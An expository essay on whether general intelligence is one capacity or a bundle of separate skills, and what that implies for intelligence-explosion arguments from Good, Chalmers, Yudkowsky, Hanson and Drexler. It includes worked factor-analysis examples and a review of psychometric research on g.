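# Is general intelligence one capacity or a bundle of separate skills?

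## What the question asks and how a common factor is measured

General intelligence is the ability to do well at many different kinds of mental work, including kinds that a person or machine has not met before. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what explains it. On the unitary view, one underlying capacity drives performance across most cognitive tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. On the bundle view, intelligence is a collection of separate competences, such as arithmetic, navigation and reading other people's motives, and each needs its own data, training or evolution. A mind might also fall between these views, with a few broad capacities, or with one capacity that matters a great deal for mathematics but hardly at all for tact.

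The disagreement matters for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that some version of this loop already operates, citing AI companies' reports that AI has sped up their own research. If a system that gets better at AI research also gets better at medicine, engineering and persuasion, the loop improves all of these abilities. If the gain is limited to AI research, the other abilities improve only as fast as people or machines work on each of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has long leaned towards the first view and the economist Robin Hanson towards the second.

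### Where the unitary view enters Good's argument

The argument for an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can. Those machines could then design even better ones, and, in Good's words, "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

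Good's argument picks one activity, the design of machines, from a long list and draws a conclusion about the whole list. This causes no problem for the first machine, because Good defines it as superior at every activity. His definition does not cover the second machine, which he calls "better". Someone who holds the bundle view will ask what it is better at, since it might design machines superbly and be no better than the first machine at diplomacy. "Better" has a single meaning that Good can apply to each generation of machines only if abilities at the different activities rise and fall together.

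A side remark by Good also suggests a single capacity. He thought it fairly probable that, if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human attainments, they could reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. That guess is much more natural if intelligence is one quantity that increases with spending than if it is several hundred separate competences, some of which might cost far more to improve than others.

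The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, also thinks the most natural reading of Good assumes an unambiguous concept of general intelligence that applies to machines. Thorstad grants the concept for the sake of argument and instead attacks the growth assumptions, arguing in part that good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. His objection would hold even if the unitary view were correct, because a single capacity could improve every skill and still grow slowly.

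Modern mathematical treatments still represent intelligence as a single quantity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes the standard equation, dA/dt = kAʳ, where the single variable A measures all of an AI system's cognitive capability, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly present capability feeds into further progress. Capability grows exponentially when r equals 1 and faster than any exponential when r is above 1. In the latter case, the equation gives infinite capability at a finite date, though Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally.

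Ord points out that several recent models avoid the difficulty of measuring intelligence by letting A stand for computational efficiency. In these models, an AI that already does research as well as a human comes to need less computation, so the same computers can do the work of more researchers. He calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and says the task of modelling an actual intelligence explosion remains. A thousandfold increase in the number of AI researchers is well defined whether intelligence is one capacity or a bundle of skills, but it doesn't show what those researchers can do outside research.

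The bundle view also gives a reason to doubt that AI could keep speeding up its own development, since AI research combines writing code, choosing experiments, reading results and managing computing resources. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports one suggestion that more even ability across domains would make rapid acceleration more likely, because models could then improve themselves in every necessary area without getting stuck where they lack competence. On that reasoning, separate competences could stall an intelligence explosion before it could spread to other fields.

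Some researchers go further and deny that even humans are general. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that humans are good at the tasks evolution prepared them for and don't see how narrow that range is. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the best human chess player ever but is bad at chess by any standard except the human one, since writing a program that plays far better is not particularly difficult. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, objects that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little of any of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Yann LeCun, a co-author of the paper, had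 earlier dismissed the concept of general intelligence on a podcast, and Hassabis called him "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

Much of that quarrel is about how wide a range of problems humans can handle, not whether a single capacity handles the problems within that range. A capacity could be useless for most conceivable problems and still be a single capacity across the problems people care about, which is all Good's argument requires. Goldfeder and colleagues also make a second argument, which bears directly on the bundle view. They argue that a learning system gains by fitting its target, so one that concentrates its resources on a narrow task will usually beat one that spreads them over unrelated tasks. They draw on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method is best for every problem.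 But the theorem averages over all possible problems, including endless patternless ones, so little follows from it about whether coding and physics share structure that one method could exploit.

### Chalmers's repair

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) carefully restates Good's argument. His first version assumes that intelligence is a single thing that can be measured and compared between systems. It also relies on a "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail if a 10% gain in one generation yielded only 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. Chalmers acknowledges the first assumption and drops it in a section titled "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence".

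He starts with any specific cognitive capacity G, such as programming ability. For each system, he then defines G′ as the highest level of G that the system could give to something it builds. G is self-amplifying, starting from humans, if humans can build a system with more G than they have, and if any proportional gain in G along the line of descent that follows brings at least as large a proportional gain in G′.

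Growth follows from applying these conditions repeatedly. Suppose humans build a system with 10% more G than their own. That system can build one with at least 10% more again, and so on, so after n generations G is at least 1.1ⁿ times the human level. It reaches a hundred times the human level within 49 generations. So far, the argument has shown growth only in programming ability.

Chalmers then introduces H, another capacity that people care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning. He requires that G "loosely track" H. This means that for any level of H, however high, there must be a level of G above which every system exceeds that level of H. If G then explodes, so does H, though the two may grow at different rates. If a hundredfold gain in H required a thousandfold gain in G, and G grew 10% per generation, the process would take 73 generations instead of 49. The conclusion holds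 "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers means disasters, shortages of resources, or a decision by humans or machines not to build the next system.

Where Good had a single quantity, Chalmers has a capacity, G, that drives improvement, and a correlation between G and other abilities. Statisticians compute correlations from existing systems, but for other abilities to track G, the correlation must hold among systems nobody has built yet, after a long process of increasing G. Two abilities that are correlated today might stop being correlated once designers put all their effort into one of them. The dispute between the two views is therefore now about whether the correlation would persist as G increases.

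Chalmers loosens the requirement in two ways. First, the coupling has to hold only within one type of system, such as a family of designs, as long as each successive system is of that type. Second, G can track the ability to create systems that have H, rather than H itself. For example, he observes that skill at designing machines probably has little to do with happiness but may have more to do with the ability to make happy machines.

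With this second allowance, the bundle view also permits an intelligence explosion. A superb designer of AI systems could build a good chemist, then a good negotiator, and so on, even if no single capacity underlies all these skills. But each skill would be a separate project. If each needs its own data, the designer must obtain data on how drugs act in the body or how negotiations end, and some of that data can be collected only as fast as patients respond and negotiators meet.

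Chalmers regards the extent of the correlation as an open question, but suspects that enough capacities will correlate to make any intelligence explosion an interesting one. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, he expressed mild disappointment that none had focused on the proportionality thesis, on which he thought the argument might largely depend. He also passed on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. In the parody, a superteacher surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities, including teaching teachers. A superteacher could therefore train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people would expect one. Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the brain would bring diminishing returns. The parody illustrates why the proportionality thesis needs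 defending as well as the correlation between capacities.

### Correlation, common cause and transfer

Claims that intelligence is one thing often conflate three questions. The correlation question is whether those who do well at one task also tend to do well at others. The common-cause question is whether a single cause explains this pattern where it occurs. The transfer question is whether training one ability also improves untrained abilities.

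In a school with pupils aged six to sixteen, vocabulary will correlate strongly with how far a pupil can throw a ball. The two have a common cause, since both grow with age. Yet a term of throwing practice will not teach anyone a new word, because practice improves throwing directly without changing the pupils' age. Both scores rise when the pupils get a year older.

A correlation depends on who is in the sample. Among only the ten-year-olds at the same school, age hardly varies, so most of the correlation disappears.

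The three questions require different kinds of evidence. Test scores can show whether abilities correlate in a given group. Showing transfer requires training one ability and then testing another. Good's argument depends on transfer, so correlation is only suggestive evidence for it. Transfer also depends on what is improved. Improving something that several abilities share, such as a learning method, can raise all of them at once, while practising one skill may raise only that skill. An AI system that does AI research could make either kind of improvement.

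### How factor analysis finds a common factor

Factor analysis, the standard tool for studying correlated abilities, starts with the correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 between two tests means that a person's score on one predicts their score on the other exactly, and higher scores go with higher scores. Zero means that the scores have no straight-line relationship, and a negative value means that high scores on one test tend to go with low scores on the other. In humans, scores on different cognitive tests all correlate positively, a finding psychologists call the positive manifold. The general factor, or g, is the single dimension that best summarises those correlations.

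To find such a dimension, the analyst first puts every test on the same scale, with an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. The simplest model then treats each score as a sum of two parts:

score on test i = λᵢ × g + a remainder specific to test i

Here g is a person's position on the common factor, also scaled to a variance of 1. The test's loading, λᵢ, is its correlation with that factor. In this model, the remainders are unrelated to g and to one another, so two tests correlate only because both depend on g, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings.

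Suppose three tests, A, B and C, give these correlations: 0.72 between A and B, 0.63 between A and C, and 0.56 between B and C. The loadings have to satisfy

λA × λB = 0.72, λA × λC = 0.63, λB × λC = 0.56.

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives λA² = 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so A has a loading of 0.9. The loadings of B and C are then 0.8 and 0.7. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for, here 81%, 64% and 49%. The average across the three tests is about 65%. The other 35% is specific to single tests or is measurement error.

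Three tests provide only a weak check on the one-factor model, because three correlations are just enough to fix three loadings. With a fourth test, the model can fail to fit the data. If test D had a loading of 0.6, its correlations under the model would be 0.54 with A, 0.48 with B and 0.42 with C. If the measured correlations are far from any pattern that one set of loadings could produce, one factor is not enough, and the analyst has to add others.

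Many studies use a similar method, principal component analysis. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variance. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights could increase the variance without limit. Principal component analysis does not separate the common part of a score from the specific part, so it gives higher percentages. For tests A, B and C, the first component accounts for about 76% of the variance, compared with 65% for the factor.

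When K tests all correlate with one another at the same value r, and r is positive, there is a simple rule. By symmetry every test gets the same weight, 1/√K, and the variance of the weighted sum comes to 1 + (K − 1)r. The total variance of K standardised tests is K, so the first component's share is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

With ten tests that correlate at 0.3, this gives (1 + 2.7)/10, or 37%. With ten tests that correlate at 0.73, it gives (1 + 6.57)/10, or about 76%. The number of tests matters too:

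| Correlation between every pair of tests | 3 tests | 10 tests | 50 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 53% | 37% | 31% |
| 0.73 | 82% | 76% | 74% |

Even three uncorrelated tests yield a component that explains a third of the variance, because each test contributes a third of the total. As the number of tests grows, this share approaches r, the correlation between the tests. A claim such as "one component explains half the variance" therefore means little without the number of tests.

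Even if a single factor fits the correlations between tests perfectly, showing that they have a single cause requires other evidence. For example, three tests could draw on three unrelated abilities: memory, speed and vocabulary. The first test uses memory and speed equally, the second speed and vocabulary, and the third vocabulary and memory. Any two tests share one ability, so their scores correlate at 0.5. Factor analysis returns a single factor with a loading of 0.71 on every test, which reproduces the correlations exactly, even though no ability is used in all three tests. Training speed would raise scores on the first two tests but not the third, whereas the single factor would lead one to expect gains on all three.

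### From people to AI models

The arithmetic is the same when the rows of the table are AI models instead of people. The tests are then benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare models. Most of these models are language models, neural networks that learn from text, and their developers train them in stages.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, and training rewards successful outputs, which makes similar outputs more likely. Good expected something similar in 1965, when he imagined an artificial neural network that learns by "positive and negative reinforcement".

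The transfer question takes a different form at each stage of training. Pretraining text covers almost every subject, so a model that improves in every area during pretraining may have acquired one broad capacity or many narrow ones in parallel. Reinforcement learning usually targets specific tasks, often in coding or mathematics, where a program can check the answer, so researchers can measure whether other abilities also improve.

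## The Yudkowsky–Hanson dispute over what separates humans from apes

Chalmers's version of the argument works only if other abilities rise along with the ability to design AI systems. Human evolution may offer a precedent for this, since humans outdo every other ape at mathematics, engineering and politics. In 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued over why humans pulled ahead, in posts on a blog they shared that were later collected as *The Hanson–Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is a nickname for an abrupt, local intelligence explosion, in which a single AI project goes from being weaker than a person to being stronger than the rest of the world within weeks or less. Yudkowsky thinks a modest set of changes to the ape brain produced a general ability to learn and plan. Hanson thinks the brain is a large store of useful parts, and that humans pulled ahead because they could pass inventions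 on to one another.

### A small change with wide effects

Yudkowsky starts from how little humans differ biologically from chimpanzees. The two species share about 95% of their DNA, and human brains are only about three times as large. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, about as many as another primate's brain would have if scaled up to that size. The human and chimpanzee lineages split roughly seven million years ago, or some 280,000 generations at 25 years each. Evolution could have added some new mental mechanisms in that time, but hardly a separate one for everything humans do well. It could not have added any specifically for calculus or spaceflight, because no ancestor practised them.

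Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but neither can borrow from the other. A person can look at both and picture a dam with a honeycomb structure inside it. Yudkowsky infers that humans have a capacity to learn how very different domains work and to make plans that combine knowledge from them. His example of a system without this capacity is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo could choose excellent moves, but it could never have come up with a plan to telephone Lee at night to tire him out, because that requires knowledge of people, sleep and telephones.

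One capacity can serve so many purposes only if the tasks have more in common than they appear to. An ancient Greek would have seen little connection between steering a ship, working iron and fighting with a spear. Someone who knows a little neuroscience can see that all three require constantly correcting one's movements, which the cerebellum helps to do. A brain that did this better would make its owner a better sailor, smith and soldier. Yudkowsky argues that because learning about the brain has revealed such hidden similarities, people should expect to find more as they learn more, and should already assume that tasks have more in common than they can see.

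That step works only if researchers keep finding similarities, and neuroscientists have also found specialised areas, such as a patch of cortex that responds mainly to faces. But a general learning process can produce specialised areas too. Literate adults have a small region of visual cortex that responds to written words. Writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for evolution to have produced a region for reading, so learning must have shaped it. Finding modules in an adult brain therefore doesn't show that each one evolved for its task.

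Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" still to be discovered, and offers the human brain as proof that it exists. Yudkowsky's looser hypothesis allows for new algorithms, improvements to old ones, larger brains and other resources, and he admits that nobody knows how many such changes there were. In his account, they all help with problems that many tasks share. His view is still unitary in the sense that matters for an intelligence explosion, because improving any of those ingredients would improve many abilities, but it doesn't imply that there is a single core to discover.

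Yudkowsky gives much less weight to the correlations between human test scores. He writes that someone trying to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay up at all, and would learn little from a factor that predicts which pigeons fly faster and turn more tightly. He counts human g as some evidence for general intelligence, but considers the gap between humans and chimpanzees far stronger evidence that a species' ability to land probes on Mars is correlated with its ability to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

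But only humans do either, and they differ from chimpanzees in many ways at once, including language, long childhoods and the size of the groups they cooperate in. We can tell from this one species that the abilities arrived together, but not which difference produced them.

### What evolution was selecting for

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky uses the same history to estimate how hard it is to increase intelligence. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first brains to something like a chimpanzee's, then a few million more to reach a human's. If each step had required exponentially more design work than the one before, the last step should have been the slowest. He concludes that returns on improving a brain did not fall steeply, at least over that range.

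Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputes what the speed of that last step shows. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano on Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2022) recounts his argument that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. It would therefore be unsurprising, he argues, if simple changes that had not been selected for earlier made them much better at all three. Scott Alexander compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions, but only because the company had neglected something obvious. AI developers care about usefulness from the start, so Christiano expects them to find the easy gains as they go, making progress smoother.

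Yudkowsky replied that natural selection had no way to train an animal separately in nuclear physics, metallurgy and everything else a nuclear plant requires. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, he argued, produced brains that could later learn all of it. He granted that the curve may look different when engineers deliberately aim for generality. Alexander concluded that one should not rely too heavily on the chimpanzee comparison.

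Christiano's objection is more about how fast abilities improve than about whether intelligence is one capacity. If simple changes to a chimpanzee could improve its technology, science and culture together, those abilities share something. Someone could therefore accept all of Christiano's claims about smooth progress and still think intelligence is a single capacity.

Brain size alone doesn't explain the human lead either. Alexander notes that the step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee involved about the same fourfold increase in neurons as the step from chimpanzee to human, but with much less impressive results. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, describes a gradual change in *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* (2023), likening a bigger brain and a longer childhood to a larger AI model that trains for longer. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, instead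 describes a threshold, with the difference in understanding and technology between chimpanzees and modern humans going from zero to one, beginning with symbolic language. On this account nobody can repeat the step, because humans already have language. An AI system might use language far better than people do, but it could not have the kind of advantage over people that people have over animals without language.

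### Hanson's thousands of modules

In a passage that Luke Muehlhauser posted in 2016, Hanson lists the evidence his opponents cite: the breadth of human abilities, the human victory over other primates, the common factor in IQ scores and the biases in human reasoning. He thinks a brain made of many separate modules explains much of this just as well. By "intelligence" he means average performance over many mental tasks, and most tasks use many modules. People with good modules will therefore do well at most tasks, even if each module varies independently of the others. In his view, human modules need not differ much from those of other primates, as long as they differ enough to let people pass on innovations.

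Hanson compares intelligence to the productivity of a nation. Rich countries tend to have better roads, courts, schools and factories than poor ones, and economists can sum up the result in one number. But a government that wants to raise that number has to improve each of those things by its own methods.

Hanson parodied the assumption that intelligence is one capacity in his 2011 post "The Betterness Explosion". Suppose someone discovered a general theory of how to make things better. They could use it to improve their health, their wealth and the theory itself, and soon everything around them. Nobody expects this, because making better tea and making better cars share no useful mechanism. Critics of the parody reply that the tasks people group under "intelligence" may have far more in common than the things people call "better". The parody shows that things grouped under one word need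 not share a cause, but it doesn't settle whether the tasks grouped under "intelligence" do.

Hanson's positive argument is that a system performing well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, and one that innovates much better across that range needs better versions of most of them. If overall performance is the average over a thousand equally important modules, doubling the quality of one raises it by 0.1%, while a 10% improvement to something they all use raises it by 10%. Hanson thinks nearly all progress comes from improving modules piece by piece, and that this is too much work for a small project to do faster than the whole world.

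Hanson says that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture (the overall design of a system) make a huge difference compared with another. In 2008 he also cited Douglas Engelbart, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. Engelbart's group invented the mouse and anticipated much of modern computing, but its gains never compounded into a lead over everyone else. Hanson compares the mistake to that of a medieval blacksmith who hears that industry is coming and imagines forging an industry in his workshop, when an industry consists of thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

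Later progress counts against some of Hanson's position. In 2014 he thought that software might take centuries to rival human abilities, but AI systems already rival them in many fields. They got there largely by training one kind of network on more data with more computing power, rather than through people writing thousands of modules by hand. However, the same history fits his claim that most software innovation follows from better hardware. He could also answer that the useful pieces still exist, and that the training data supplies them.

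### Culture, and a test of toddlers against apes

Hanson's remark about passing on innovations fits a fuller explanation of the human lead by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich argues that humans owe their dominance mainly to knowledge accumulated over generations, and much less to individual cleverness. He describes explorers who starved in places where local people lived comfortably. Robert Burke and William Wills, stranded in the Australian interior in 1861, ate nardoo, a fern that the local people also ate. The two men had the same kind of brain as the local people but didn't know how to prepare the fern properly, so it slowly poisoned them while they went hungry.

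If the explanation is right, a human brain without its cultural inheritance should not perform much better than an ape's. The psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues tested something close to this in 2007. They gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged about two and a half, who could already use some language but had no schooling. The physical tasks tested understanding of space, quantity and causality, for example by having participants track a hidden reward or judge which of two amounts was larger. The social tasks involved copying a demonstrated solution, understanding gestures such as pointing, and working out what someone was looking at or trying to do.

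| Group | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | 33–36% |

The children were no better than the chimpanzees at reasoning about objects, but about twice as good at the social tasks. A general capacity that improved every skill should have given them a lead on both kinds of task. Herrmann and her colleagues concluded that humans have evolved specialised social skills, which let children learn from the people around them and develop their other abilities from there.

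Defenders of a general capacity can reasonably point out that many of the apes were older than the children, some of them adults, while a toddler's brain still has years of growth ahead. An anonymous reviewer on Alexander's blog, criticizing a popular book that used these results, similarly asked why nobody had compared human toddlers with ape toddlers. A powerful general learner might also excel first at learning from other people, since they are its richest source of information. Comparing adults would not settle this, because human adults have had decades of culture as well as a different brain.

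The reverse experiment is more informative. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took an infant chimpanzee named Gua into their home and raised her alongside their baby son for nine months. Gua matched or beat the boy at some early tasks, but she never learned to speak. Access to human culture isn't enough without a brain that can absorb it, so Henrich's explanation needs a biological difference too. The two sides disagree about whether that difference is a narrow talent for imitation and communication, or a better way of learning anything, with other people merely being the best teachers.

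The answer affects how AI could become more capable. *Limits to Learning* uses Henrich's work to argue that data sets a fundamental limit on intelligence, noting that crows, elephants, dolphins and apes have all converged on similar levels. If humans escaped that limit by pooling what they learned, a language model trained on their writing gets most of the benefit at once. Going further would require new observations, which redesigning the model can't supply. If the human advantage instead lies in the learning process, a better process could extract more from the same observations.

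### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, combined the idea of fast AI progress with a view close to Hanson's. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes what he calls comprehensive AI services. A service is a system that performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and delivers a result. It needs no lasting goals of its own and no skills outside its task.

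Developing AI is also a set of such tasks. One service might propose a training method, another write the code, a third run tests and a fourth check the results for safety, while people decide which products to build. As these services improve, they speed up the development of their successors. In Drexler's account, AI technology can therefore improve itself without any agent that rewrites itself, just as machine tools are used to make better machine tools.

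In this model, general intelligence is a property of the whole collection of services. When someone needs a service that doesn't exist, the development services build it, as a skilled AI designer could in Chalmers's argument. The collection grows faster when new services can reuse more of what already exists. If a chemistry service and a negotiation service can start from the same trained network, the second takes little extra work once the first is built.

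Hanson discussed Drexler's proposal in a post called "How Lumpy AI Services?", where he asked whether AI progress comes in a few large advances or many small ones. A large advance that improved hundreds of services could put its owner far ahead. With small advances, firms would buy and sell services much as they do now, and a lead in one area would bring little advantage in another. Yudkowsky would reply that planning often crosses the boundaries between services, as in the example of telephoning the Go player. A company can coordinate specialists to do that, but the coordinator has to understand what each specialist is doing, and that work is itself quite general.

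### Whether a rough correlation is enough

In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned the Bitter Lesson* (2023), Alexander argues that the explosion argument doesn't need a deep theory of what intelligence is. He compares intelligence to strength. Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, whether one measures grip, lifting or boxing. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, since Tyson might win a fight and Schwarzenegger might lift more. "Strength" is still a useful word because its components correlate, and it would stop being useful if arm strength were unrelated to grip strength. Similarly, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, though nobody can say whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

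The "bitter lesson" of the title comes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who observed that general methods that use more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on researchers' knowledge of a field. Alexander expects a large enough network, cleverly arranged and with enough training data, to become smarter than humans in many ways, though perhaps not in all. He adds that humans don't beat chimpanzees at everything either.

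*Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* objects that human abilities correlate largely because humans share one design, with working vision, long-term memory and language, while AI systems need not share a design. GPT-4 would probably do very well in a written test on the rules of football but could not take part in a physical test of the game. It makes little sense to ask whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car. One reader replies that recent AI gains came mostly from larger models and more training data, which could matter for AI in the way that neuron quality matters for people. The same reader thinks the argument for an intelligence explosion survives, only "slightly weaker", if intelligence is a bundle of capacities.

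*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that intelligence can't literally grow exponentially unless minds can be ranked on a single scale. But a forecast doesn't need such a scale if it claims instead that some future system will beat every human at nearly every task. Alexander sees the same relation between Einstein and the toddler.

The harder problem is that a correlation between two skills does not show that improving one will improve the other. Alexander cites the mathematics and verbal sections of the SAT, an American university entrance test, which correlate at 0.72. Suppose skill at AI research and skill at medicine also correlate at 0.72 across AI systems, because both depend on one shared ability plus something specific to each. If the next improvement draws on the shared and specific parts in the same proportions as past differences between systems did, a gain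 of one standard deviation in AI research brings an expected gain of 0.72 standard deviations in medicine. If the improvement comes entirely from practice at AI research, performance in medicine does not improve.

Alexander has conceded that his argument shows only that an intelligence explosion is possible. A rough correlation is enough to support that claim, since it answers the complaint that "intelligence" refers to nothing. The argument is weaker if intelligence is a bundle, and how much weaker depends on how many capacities need separate work. An AI system that excels at research could work on five capacities one after another, but if there are thousands, as Hanson supposes, the explosion could be slow to spread beyond research.

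## The general factor in human test scores

The SAT correlation that Alexander cites is one instance of a much wider pattern. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well at one mental task tended to do well at others, even when the tasks seemed to have little in common. He proposed that performance on every test depends on one general ability, which he labelled g, and on another specific to that test. Psychologists still call the general factor g. They have confirmed the pattern many times but disagree about what causes it. Only some of the causes they have proposed would let one improvement raise every ability.

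### What psychologists agree on

The American psychologist John Carroll reanalysed the correlations from more than 400 twentieth-century studies. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that he found positive correlations between the tests in every study, including those by researchers who had denied that a general factor existed. In each study, a general component accounted for about 40% of the differences between people, and sometimes more. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual range as 40–60%.

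Modest correlations between tests can produce shares this large. Procopio, Keser and colleagues (2025) put the average correlation between two cognitive tests at about 0.30 in *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability*. In the earlier table, the first principal component of ten tests with correlations of that size accounted for 37% of the variance, close to Carroll's figure.

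Deary and colleagues reject the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's argument in *The Mismeasure of Man* that g is an inevitable product of factor analysis. Factor analysis always returns a factor, but it cannot make the correlations between tests positive. If people with good memories had tended to be poor at reasoning, memory and reasoning tests would have had loadings of opposite sign on the factor, and nobody would have called it general intelligence.

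Spearman also expected that psychologists would get much the same measure of g whichever tests they used, provided the tests were varied enough. Wendy Johnson and her colleagues checked this by comparing the general factors from different batteries, or sets of tests. According to Procopio and colleagues, the factors correlated at 0.99, so they ranked people in almost exactly the same order.

The scores also predict performance at school and at work. Deary and colleagues report that researchers have found correlations of up to 0.8 between intelligence scores at about age 11 and national examination results at 16. Correlations with job performance are moderate, and somewhat higher in more complex jobs. But PsyPost's *Specific cognitive skills rival general intelligence in predicting socioeconomic success* describes an analysis of two groups of young Americans, 11,914 and 7,008 people, who took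 a ten-part military aptitude test. The researchers separated g from three narrower abilities, which they labelled tech, speed and math-verbal, and found that these predicted later success about as well as g did.

Good predictions don't show that g is a cause. A credit score predicts whether someone will repay a loan, but it only summarises past behaviour.

### Thurstone's objection and the hierarchy

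In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone argued that one number hides what is most interesting about a mind, since two people with the same total score could have very different strengths. Using factor analysis, he identified seven "primary mental abilities", including verbal comprehension, facility with numbers, spatial visualisation and memory. The same correlations can support both Spearman's description and Thurstone's, just as a surveyor can describe the same field with different pairs of axes. Thurstone chose his axes so that each test depended on as few factors as possible.

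Thurstone's abilities correlated with one another, so analysts could apply factor analysis to the abilities instead of the tests, and they again found a general factor. Most psychologists now combine the two descriptions in the three-level Cattell–Horn–Carroll model. *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* describes a common version with g at the top, nine broad abilities in the middle and more than a hundred narrow ones at the bottom. The broad abilities include processing speed, short-term memory, visuospatial ability and crystallised intelligence (learned knowledge such as vocabulary). In this model, a person's score on a vocabulary test depends on g, verbal ability, skill at that kind of test, and luck on the day.

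Average vocabulary and general knowledge stay fairly stable from young adulthood into old age, while speed, memory and abstract reasoning decline. Yet the declining abilities tend to fall together, and Deary and colleagues attribute half or more of the differences in how fast people decline to a common component. Together, these findings fit a hierarchy of abilities better than they fit Spearman's single factor or seven unrelated abilities.

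But the hierarchy describes correlations without explaining them. Conway and colleagues praise the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model as a description but deny that it is a psychological theory, because it doesn't explain what happens in someone's head during a test. Both those who think intelligence is one capacity and those who think it is a bundle of skills can accept the model.

### A single cause

To explain g, Spearman suggested that people differ in something like mental energy, which they can direct at any task. Arthur Jensen, the best-known later defender of g, thought it reflected a biological property of the brain. Others have proposed processing speed, working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it), control of attention, and how well the mitochondria in cells supply energy.

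Factor analysis can identify a real common cause. For example, readings from several poor thermometers in many places will correlate, and factor analysis will recover a single factor, temperature, which causes them all. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) contrast temperature with an economic index, which summarises many activities but causes none of them. They complain that after a century of research there is still no consensus on where g comes from.

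If g is like temperature, the simplest form of the unitary view is correct. Raising a person's g by one standard deviation would then raise their score on every test in proportion to that test's loading on g, so their score on a test with a loading of 0.7 would rise by 0.7 standard deviations.

### Thomson's pool of small elements

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that scores can correlate in Spearman's pattern without a general ability. He later developed this into a theory in which the mind contains a very large number of small elements called bonds, which might be inherited traits, pieces of information or habits of thought. Each test draws on some of these bonds, and two tests correlate because they share some.

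Suppose there are 1,000 elements, and a person's strength in one is unrelated to their strength in any other. Each test draws on a random 500 of them, and the score is the sum of the person's strengths in those 500. Two such tests will share about 250 elements. If each element has a variance of 1, each test has a variance of 500 and the shared part has a variance of about 250, so the correlation between the tests is about 250/500, or 0.5.

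The fractions need not be equal. If one test draws on a fraction p₁ of N elements and another on a fraction p₂, they share p₁p₂N elements on average, so

correlation = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂).

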